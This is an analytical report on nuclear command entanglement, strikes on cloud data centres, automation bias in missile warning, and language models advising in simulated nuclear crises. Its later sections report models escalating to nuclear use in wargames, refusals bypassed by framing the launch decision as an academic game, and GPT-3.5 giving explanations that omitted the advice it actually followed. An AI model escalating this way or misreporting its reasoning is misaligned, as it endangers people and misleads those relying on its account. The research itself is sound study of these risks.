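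The term "dual-use" can be confusing. Nuclear analysts use it for equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, such as a warning satellite, while lawyers use it for objects that serve both armed forces and civilians, such as a data centre with a military customer.

### One strike on a warning satellite

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace developed the best-known version of the argument in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach satellites and radars far from any battlefield. American infrared satellites watch for nuclear attack, but they also alert missile defences to conventional missiles, so an enemy firing conventional missiles has a reason to destroy the satellites. Acton calls this an "incidental attack" because it weakens nuclear command as a side effect.

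*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) describes a hypothetical conflict in which Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe and American defences stop them. To get its missiles through, Russia attacks the US early-warning system, for instance by destroying a satellite.

Washington might conclude that Russia was blinding the defences before a limited nuclear strike on the United States. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". The mistake would be understandable because the satellite is a sensible first target in both plans.

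The same strike could also create pressure through what Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". In a nuclear war, the United States would try to destroy enemy weapons before launch and intercept the rest, which requires working satellites. Leaders who were losing satellites might fear losing this option before the war turned nuclear, even if they did not expect an immediate nuclear attack. In a preface added after publication, Acton says he doesn't think such operations would succeed against Russia or China, but that leaders who have planned for them may be reluctant to give them up, partly because they may not realise how badly the operations would work.

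The third mechanism, crisis instability, is the fear of being disarmed. Washington has little such fear today, so a Chinese example is clearer. If the United States destroyed a Chinese warning satellite to protect its own conventional operations, Beijing might expect attacks on its nuclear missiles to follow. It might then threaten to use them, or use some, while it still could. The pressure would be greater if China planned to launch as soon as it detected an attack, because that plan depends on the satellites.

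Acton considers nuclear use possible in each case but thinks other responses are more likely. The United States might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or it might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China after avoiding such targets earlier. China might disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, and Washington might read this as preparation for an attack.

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls the threat disproportionate and warns that others may dismiss it as bluster. He adds that entanglement can grow without any change to the warning satellites themselves. Ground radars mostly cannot see long-range hypersonic gliders, so satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. If the United States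 deployed conventional gliders, Russian and perhaps Chinese warning satellites would gain a role in conventional war, giving Washington a reason to attack them.

An intrusion into a computer network is harder to interpret than an explosion. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that a state may not be able to tell in time whether an intruder is spying on its warning system or preparing to disable it. Malware meant for a conventional network could spread to a nuclear one, or a third country could be responsible. A false missile alarm ends when no missiles arrive, but a suspected cyberattack has no such end point because a state that finds nothing may conclude that the attacker is well hidden.

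### Central nodes and trust in data

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks the danger depends on the shape of the network. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article subtitled "Networked Instability?", borrows from network theory. A network with many small nodes and several paths between them survives the loss of a good number of nodes. One that relies on a few large hubs can collapse when it loses one. Combining this difference with entanglement gives her four predictions:

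| | A few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems mixed | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use, after a conventional attack that the target misreads | Highest chance of accidental use, because complexity hides faults |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Highest chance of deliberate use, because an attacker knows what it is hitting | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

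Her prediction for a few separate hubs is a problem for supporters of strict separation. Moving nuclear command into a handful of dedicated centres would make it less likely that a conventional attack hits it by mistake, but it would also show an enemy planning a first strike where to aim. Many separate centres would avoid both problems but cost the most.

Modern warning networks have many sensors, so blinding one achieves little. But the sensors send their data to a few processing centres, increasingly built on cloud computing, which handle conventional and nuclear information together. Schneider expects backup generators and manual alternatives to limit the effect of a cyberattack on a centre's power or cooling. She worries more about an attacker who alters the data. If operators don't understand the algorithms that process it, even a small manipulation could make them distrust everything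 on their screens. Forces already on high alert might then use a weapon by accident.

These hypotheses are theoretical, and distrust could also have the opposite effect. The officers of 1979 and 1980 distrusted their displays and held back. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. Her argument is more convincing for a state that has already given lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, since a confused officer there could do much more harm.

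### Would a leader really respond with nuclear weapons?

The most direct criticism of entanglement theory is *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, by Kroenig and Massa (2021) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They argue that the theory's supporters write about "pressures" and "spirals" without explaining why a leader would choose to start a nuclear war. They think most versions of the theory assume that a state must use its weapons or lose them, which they call a false dilemma because leaders nearly always have other options. They also find no support for the theory in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan. In their view, the United States can keep its own dual-use systems and continue to target those of its adversaries.

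This criticism only partly undermines Acton's argument. Misinterpreted warning doesn't require a leader to fear losing the whole arsenal, and the nuclear use he considers most likely is a limited strike to frighten the opponent into backing down. But Kroenig and Massa are right to ask for more, because Acton shows only that such a chain of events is possible and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

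The historical record offers limited reassurance. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have destroyed another's warning satellites in a war. In a closer case, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which supports the sceptics. However, an American attack on the radar would have been a harder test, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons either and Moscow had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow.

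Schneider herself reports a similar objection to her predictions about cyberattacks. Studies of many real cyber operations, along with wargames and survey experiments, have found little sign that cyberattacks lead to violence. Their effects are often temporary, and people seem to react less emotionally to them than to bombs. An ordinary intrusion is therefore unlikely to cause a nuclear crisis, but these findings may not apply to an intrusion found inside a nuclear warning system during a war.

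### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike.

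Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. A customer who kept copies in only those two zones would have lost access to both. The zones were separate enough to contain an ordinary breakdown in one building, but not to withstand several drone strikes on the same morning.

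EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reports that the failures affected the ride-hailing service Careem, the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, and services at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD. The Emirati data centres were still not working normally eleven days later. SMEX, a digital-rights group, reports that further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon sites in Bahrain in March and April, and that Amazon expected full restoration to take months. American and Israeli forces reportedly hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

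*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) notes that the Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the Gulf strikes. According to Lawfare, Iran argued that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The Intercept (2026) reports that on 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of other facilities in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centres, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

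Nobody has publicly established that any armed force used the damaged sites. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, gives the most detailed account of what remains unknown. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but it requires contractors to store its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt think that if the Pentagon used the Gulf sites at all, it more likely ran AI there than stored data, because a nearby computer responds faster. They found no public information on whether the strikes affected American military operations.

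No link between these data centres and nuclear command is publicly known either. Neither Iran nor the two Gulf states have nuclear weapons, and the American storage rule makes it unlikely that Washington kept sensitive nuclear data there. The strikes are therefore weak evidence on whether an attack on a cloud would cause nuclear escalation. But they show that a state at war may bomb a commercial cloud data centre because it believes, or claims, that an enemy is using it. If part of a nuclear command system ever ran in such a building, the attacker might not know.

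### When a hospital's data centre becomes a military objective

Suppose a data centre stores a hospital's patient records and also runs a program that helps an army choose targets. Under Additional Protocol I, the building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but its basic rules on targeting bind them as customary law.

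Klonowska and Schmitt explain that a contract between the army and the cloud company is not enough to make a building a military objective. This particular building must serve military action now, or the army must intend it to. Having trained a military model there last year doesn't count if the army no longer uses the site. Once the targeting program is running there, the building probably meets the test. Under the prevailing view, the whole building then becomes a military objective, including the hospital's servers. Backup copies elsewhere reduce the advantage of destroying the building but do not restore its protection.

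An attacker who is unsure whether a building is a military target must by law treat it as civilian. This rule is hard to apply to a cloud, because providers move work between sites and outsiders can't see which programs are running in a given building. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) identifies this opacity as the main difficulty.

The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that damage to the hospital's servers does not count as civilian harm because the servers are part of a military objective, while the ICRC holds that it does. On either view, an attacker must count patients who would foreseeably die because the hospital lost its records, but not customers who merely cannot check their bank balance.

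The attacker must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If a cyber operation could cut off the army's access but not the hospital's, the attacker would have to consider it before sending a drone, under the ICRC's approach.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Gulf strikes were war crimes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) says they likely were, while Klonowska and Schmitt think the public information does not allow a definite judgement. The more cautious view fits the evidence better, because the answer depends on how the sites were used and what Iranian commanders knew beforehand. One argument against Iran may also depend on a translation. Klonowska and Schmitt quote state television as saying the aim was "to identify" the centres' military role, which would mean Iran attacked to find out what that role was. In The Intercept's translation, the aim was to "highlight"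 that role, which would imply that Iran thought it already knew.

The defending side must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military work away from them. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest three ways to do this with cloud computing. An army could use its own data centres, as South Korea does. Because of this separation, a North Korean attack on South Korea's military data centre in 2017 did not affect civilian services. An army could also use separate modules supplied by a commercial company. If neither is possible, it could at least avoid buildings that serve hospitals and banks. Buzatu also recommends separation as far as feasible, with strict compartments where it is not.

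This duty is the closest that existing law comes to requiring command systems to stay off shared infrastructure. But it allows exceptions for military necessity, and Israel argues that commercial clouds provide computing power it could not get from its own data centres. The duty also exists to protect civilians, not to prevent escalation. An army could satisfy it, and make the hospital safer, by moving all its work to a military cloud, but Acton's problem would remain if conventional and nuclear programs still ran on the same servers.

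### Stopping missiles before launch

Conventional operations can also affect nuclear forces directly. Armed forces call attempts to stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch" because these attempts appear to the left of the launch on a timeline. The methods include bombing launchers, jamming their communications and disabling their control systems with malware.

AI could help find targets such as mobile launchers, which move and hide. Satellites in low orbit cannot watch one place continuously. Acton notes that hackers inside an opponent's command network might learn where its launchers are, especially with tools that combine large amounts of data from different sources. Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe "predictive" technologies that could reveal the movement of weapons before traditional warning systems detected it.

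Some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a picture of the launcher doesn't show which one is loaded. If American forces struck 50 launchers that software and analysts had judged to be conventional, and each had an independent 4% chance of being nuclear, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Even if the error rate fell to 1%, the chance would still be about 40%. In Russia, nuclear and conventional forces share bases for economic and administrative reasons, according to Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, so an accurate strike on a conventional unit could still damage a nuclear one.

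Better AI would reduce these mistakes, but it could increase the fear of being disarmed. A state that believed its opponent could find all its mobile missiles would have more reason to act early, even if it was wrong. It might also take risks in peacetime. Acton suggests that states afraid of cyberattack could remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, or let lower-ranking officers launch if they lost contact with the capital. A communications failure could then allow those officers to launch without an order.

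The closest real case is Ukraine's drone raid of 1 June 2025, which damaged several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons but that Russia was using to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said some of the drones switched to AI guidance after losing their signal. Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. The raid shows that such an attack need not lead to nuclear use, at least when the attacker has no nuclear weapons and most of the target's arsenal survives. The AI-assisted American strikes on Iran in 2026 are less relevant because Iran had no nuclear weapons to protect.

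### Safety in numbers

Sharing can also make command harder to disable. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States would depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces once older ones had retired. Losing two satellites could open serious gaps in a group of six but would hardly matter in a group of 300. An enemy would also gain little from shooting down one of 300, so it would have less reason to make the incidental attack that Acton fears. Commercial companies already operate that many satellites, and the military could not easily afford to build as many for nuclear command alone.

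Having many satellites protects best against weapons that destroy one at a time. Schneider argues that an attacker would need a different cyber tool for each type of sensor, but satellites from one company often share the same design, software and ground stations. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network, which served Ukrainian forces and civilians across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia. The satellite was unharmed, but users lost their connections and thousands of German wind turbines lost remote monitoring.

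Another argument for sharing is that attackers may spare systems that they or neutral countries rely on. Some of the scholars Schneider discusses expect this restraint. Iran's attack on a cloud used by banks and businesses across the Gulf weakens the argument, though a country already under heavy bombardment may be less cautious than most.

Acton finds that neither large numbers of simpler satellites nor satellites reserved for nuclear command are a perfect choice. An enemy would have no conventional military reason to attack reserved satellites, but only if it could identify them and believed they had no other use. A mixed design might provide much of the benefit of both. Nuclear command could send messages over many commercial satellites as well as its own, and combine warning data in several dedicated centres. If it moved those centres into a commercial cloud, an attack on a few buildings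 could undo the protection provided by hundreds of satellites.

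## Whether a human decision-maker would catch the error

If a fault or an attack makes a warning screen show false information, the last protection is a person who doubts it. In experiments, most people reject a machine's wrong advice when they can check it themselves, but a minority accept it. In the one experiment set in nuclear warning, that minority grew sharply after the machine had been right several times in a row.

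### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. Oko reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more, but its satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that Oko was new and had faults. He also looked for confirmation from other sources, including ground radar, and found none. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, but he reported the alarm as false.

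One success is weak evidence of how reliable such checks are. An officer who caught only one false alarm in five could still have caught this one. Petrov broke protocol by not reporting the warning as an attack, and he said his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, so another officer on the same shift might have acted differently.

American officers also recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so the evidence that people catch such errors is a little stronger than Petrov's case alone. Even if Petrov had reported the warning as real, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch. But all these officers were judging older systems, which did not produce fluent explanations or merge every sensor's data into one assessment.

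### Time, evidence, understanding and freedom

Petrov had a few minutes, information from sources other than the satellites, enough knowledge of Oko to doubt its warning, and enough freedom to report his own judgement. Someone who lacks one of these may still guess right, but a dependable check needs all four. If each were present in 80% of alarms, independently of the others, all four would be present in about 41% (0.8⁴).

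If software cuts an assessment from four minutes to one, the officer gains three minutes to check the result only if the reporting deadline stays the same. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice instead speeds up decisions to use force and creates an illusion of certainty. The argument is mainly theoretical, and its real-world comparisons come from targeting in Gaza and Ukraine, not nuclear warning.

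Independent evidence means information that has not passed through the AI. Someone who sees only the AI's output can judge whether an attack is plausible that day, but not whether the sensors detected one.

Understanding a system means knowing when it is likely to fail. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an early "hype period" in which people overrate a new technology and look less carefully for its errors. Missing an error is far more dangerous with a missile-launch detector trained on too little data than with a calculator in a restaurant.

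An officer's freedom to disagree with a warning depends on the organisation as much as on the officer's courage. An officer with no bias can still follow a wrong warning if the people who wrote the standing procedures made the original error of telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst. They could keep or change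 their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. A short course on AI could therefore lead an officer to trust AI too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a similar experiment, conducted in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer in the picture. When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of the cadets' answers switched to its mistake, compared with 18.2% of the comparison group's. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

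The cadets also responded sensibly to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described it as thoroughly tested, and about as often whether it was an AI or a human. This suggests training can help, but the comparison with the public can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for knowledge of AI, but not for the three years between the surveys.

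An error rate of 8.3% is low for one aircraft but high for a nuclear warning. Adding more officers would help little if they all looked at the same false display.

People also reject good advice, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they misread a correct display. In the West Point study, this "algorithm aversion" appeared in about 45% of the easier AI-assisted rounds in both groups, far more often than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals are about as large as the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they may have counted every such round. If so, the 45% includes people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

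### When experts do their own jobs

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. An officer who knows that millions of lives are at stake may check an AI's output more carefully than an online worker paid a few cents per answer.

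The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they liked AI. In a warning centre, the extra work might be a telephone call to a radar station while a countdown is running.

A more reliable system can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. A nuclear warning system could be right about thousands of harmless events before its first serious mistake, which would give its operators good reason to trust it when that mistake came.

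### The experiment set in nuclear warning

Only one experiment in this literature puts people in a position like Petrov's. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a test in which 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had 105 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator, to estimate the risk of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

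After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but participants with an AI adviser received advice that put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The advice was a fixed text that Tao had written to conflict with the data.

| Group | Earlier experience | Launched in the fifth crisis |
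|---|---|---|
| No AI | Indicators only | 8.8% |
| "Robust AI" | The AI had given reasonable advice four times | 31.4% |
| "Brittle AI" | The AI had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

After the system had given four good answers, participants launched at more than three times the rate, even though every one of them could see the evidence against an attack. One earlier failure by the system removed the effect. Showing officers how their system fails is therefore a promising form of training, and it costs little compared with rebuilding a network.

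The percentages fit small groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the main result would rest on 11 launches against three. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so Tao could not tell whether people trusted the AI in particular or would have followed any confident adviser. The experiment also did not test whether people who had seen the AI fail would ignore it when it was right, which in missile warning could be as serious a mistake as following wrong advice.

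Tao gave the same test to two older language models, ten times in each condition. Without the AI's advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. After the AI had repeatedly given good advice, GPT-4 launched in four of its ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation cited the warning data and did not mention the advice. An officer who asked such a model to check another model's warning could get a second confident mistake and a misleading explanation for it.

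### Language models in simulated crises

A language model might also advise leaders on how to respond once a crisis has begun. Researchers study this by having models play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Their paper, *Human vs. Machine*, is one of the few with a human benchmark.

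*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

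At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets near the fighting, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the conflict escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to the highest level. No model ever chose any of the eight options to make a concession.

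GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because each scenario had either its own time limit or none. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might give different advice when a president has six minutes to decide.

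The rules of the game explain part of the nuclear use. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In some scenarios, the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated was therefore often playing well. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another game with AI players. To the researchers' surprise, two nuclear-armed states got through a border crisis without war, at least until the researchers raised the stakes.

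A different method produced far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They asked each question five times.

| | Crisis games (February 2026) | Single questions (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Amount of play | 21 games, 329 turns | About 380,000 answers |
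| Nuclear use | Tactical use in 95% of games | Under 2% of each model's escalation answers |
| Nuclear threats | Strategic threats in 76% of games | 8% to 22% of escalation answers, depending on the model |

The two results are closer than they look, because one is measured per game and the other per answer. The games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player independently chose nuclear use in 2% of turns, at least one of them would do so in about 48% of games (1 − 0.98³²). The scoring rules and the growing conflict may account for much of the remaining difference.

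Inconsistency may be a bigger problem in an adviser than aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the recommendation could change. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

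The way a question is posed can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of those models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in planning software that describes the decision differently.

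None of these studies estimates the chance of a real launch. They leave out the officers, allies and advisers who would argue with a recommendation, and the models face no real consequences for a simulated strike. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help to shape strategists' discussions. The games are informative about that role because they show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, the wording or a second attempt. A government could test for each of these effects before using a model.

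### Advice that narrows the choice or widens it

The pessimistic view is that a person at the end of an automated chain controls very little. One such person is the leader in Lin's example, who has only the AI's recommendation to go on. Tao's participants had more information, since they could read all 25 indicators, but nearly a third of the group with the reliable AI still launched.

The optimistic view starts from the fact that people make mistakes without AI. In Tao's group without AI, 8.8% launched on evidence that did not justify a launch. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Paul, 2026) cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe. Software could list innocent explanations for an alarm or suggest an option that tired advisers had overlooked.

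Some evidence suggests that models can do this. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that an opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted restraint and lost to a nuclear attack. A human could have made better use of that doubt, but only if the display had shown it alongside the prediction.

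Each view can be right about a different design. A system that gives one number and one recommendation encourages people to accept it, while one that shows the strongest evidence against its conclusion gives them something to check. None of the experiments discussed here tested the second design in a nuclear warning, so its benefit remains a reasonable guess. That design would also fail if the data were false before they reached the model, because the model would have no conflicting evidence to show.

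### The same officer, with and without a second source

Suppose a corrupted software update makes an AI display show 12 missiles launched from a submarine, due to land in ten minutes. The officer on duty is well trained, knows that the system can fail, and is allowed to disagree with it. She must report to her commanders by the fourth minute. In one version of this scenario, she has a direct telephone line to a radar crew whose screen does not depend on the AI, while in the other she has only the AI's display.

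| Minute | With the line to the radar crew | With only the AI's display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The display shows 12 missiles | The display shows 12 missiles |
| 1 | She calls the crew | She asks the AI to check again |
| 2 | The crew confirms that the radar is working | The AI repeats its warning and cites radar tracks, which the same fault created |
| 3 | Real missiles would now be in view, and the crew sees none | The display has not changed |
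| 4 | She reports a probable false alarm and keeps the line open | She reports a possible attack that she can neither confirm nor reject |
| 5–10 | Her commanders can watch for any change | The president must decide whether to believe the machine |

Suppose that, like Petrov, she first thinks the odds are even. By the third minute, the radar would show a real attack 95% of the time, and it would show false tracks 1% of the time if there were none. An empty radar screen then lowers the probability of an attack to

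(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.048, or about 5%.

If the crew had seen missiles, the probability would have risen to about 99%. The AI's second answer leaves it at 50%, because the AI would have repeated its warning whether or not the missiles were real.

More scepticism would not help an officer who has only the display, because training that made her dismiss this false alarm would also make her dismiss a real attack that looked the same. With a telephone line to the radar crew, she could tell the two apart, provided that the line doesn't run through the faulty system and the crew can answer within three minutes. If the missiles were due in five minutes and she had to report after two, the crew's answer would come too late, and she would be guessing with or without the telephone.

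## Whether separation can be built and checked

An officer who can telephone a radar crew has one source of information that a faulty AI cannot corrupt. Strict separation would extend that kind of protection to the whole command system. Engineers can separate military from civilian systems at five layers: the functions AI may perform, the models and computers, the data, the network and the site. A government could do much of this without a treaty, but its rivals would find it hard to confirm that it had.

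### Function: no AI between warning and launch order

To separate AI by function, a state first lists every step between a sensor's first detection and a launch order, including merging sensor reports and briefing the president. It then forbids AI at all of these steps. It also has to define AI, because a broad ban could cover the rule-based early-warning software that has been in use for decades and that officers could hardly do without. A practical definition would cover trained models but not software whose rules an engineer can read.

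This stops a classifier from labeling debris as a warhead, or a language model from including a nonexistent threat in a briefing. It also gives up whatever improvement in detection AI would have brought, and it leaves more work for people. People could handle the load in 1979 and the first half of 1980, when NORAD's staff held about seven conferences a day, nearly all of them routine, but today's sensors produce much more data.

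The ban does not stop AI from influencing the decision from outside. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) again names this influence as possibly the most serious risk. An intelligence summary written by a language model at noon could change how officers interpret an ambiguous alarm at three o'clock, even if their warning centre uses no AI.

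People can also gradually start using permitted tools for forbidden work, which the Federation of American Scientists calls function creep. A program that predicts when a radar needs repair could, after a few years, be helping officers decide which radar to trust. The Federation proposes a "firebreak", a rule against moving a tool to a more sensitive function without a new review, new tests and new authorisation.

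### Models and computers: dedicated, not shared

If a state allows AI somewhere in its command system, it can run a dedicated model on its own machines. A company may change its public model every few weeks, but the military's copy stays the same until staff have tested a replacement. An attacker who breaks into the public service cannot reach that copy, and a surge in civilian demand cannot slow it down.

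A copy of a commercial model keeps the original's blind spots and any hidden trigger that someone planted during training. Training a model from scratch avoids inheriting these, but it costs far more and still leaves developers without real attack data. Saltini explains that the techniques for making a model's reasoning visible currently reduce its performance. A command with a dedicated model could accept that loss in return for reasoning that its staff can follow.

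Secrecy makes a dedicated model harder to test. The company that built the original may not have clearance to see how its model fails on warning data, so the Federation recommends new ways for developers, military operators and national laboratories to work together securely. A fixed model also becomes outdated if a rival fields a new missile or the military launches a new type of satellite, because it will then receive data unlike its training examples.

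Dedicated equipment also leaves the danger of a common-cause failure if one model processes both the infrared and the radar data.

### Data: independent sensors and separate exercises

Two sensors give independent warnings only if officers can see each one's data without a shared program in between. This requires duplicate processing and displays, and people trained to use both.

Keeping exercises apart from live systems requires more than care, since simulated missiles reached live warning computers three times between November 1979 and March 1980. A separate test facility, like the one the US Air Force built afterwards, removes the need to run tests on live equipment. Engineers can also have each live sensor digitally sign its reports with a secret key, and have the live display reject any report without a valid signature. A simulator has different keys, so its missiles would not appear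 on the live display even if someone connected the wrong cable.

Signatures would probably have blocked the test scenario of November 1979. They might not have stopped the chip fault of 1980, because a computer that garbles the numbers before signing a message produces a false report with a valid signature. Signatures could also cause the display to reject a real warning if a key had expired or been damaged, so officers would need to see that the system had rejected something, and why.

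Training data also need protection. Su and colleagues warn that a model's opacity could hide the effects of corrupted data. A military can reduce this risk by testing the model on recordings that its developer never handled. Such tests would expose many ordinary errors but could miss a flaw that only one rare signal triggers.

### Network: isolated or one-way links

An isolated network has no connection to any other. If officers need outside information, engineers can install a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, so data can't travel back, whatever the software does.

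Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report, describes an unattributed proposal to physically isolate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence data would reach command centres only through one-way links, with a human operator at each. This is a weak source, but the engineering it describes is well established.

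What a one-way link protects depends on its direction. An inward link stops the AI network from extracting secrets from the command centre, but false reports can still get in, and the operator has to catch them. With an outward link, the warning network sends copies of its data to the AI and accepts nothing back. The AI therefore can't alter what officers see on their screens, but secrets can leak out.

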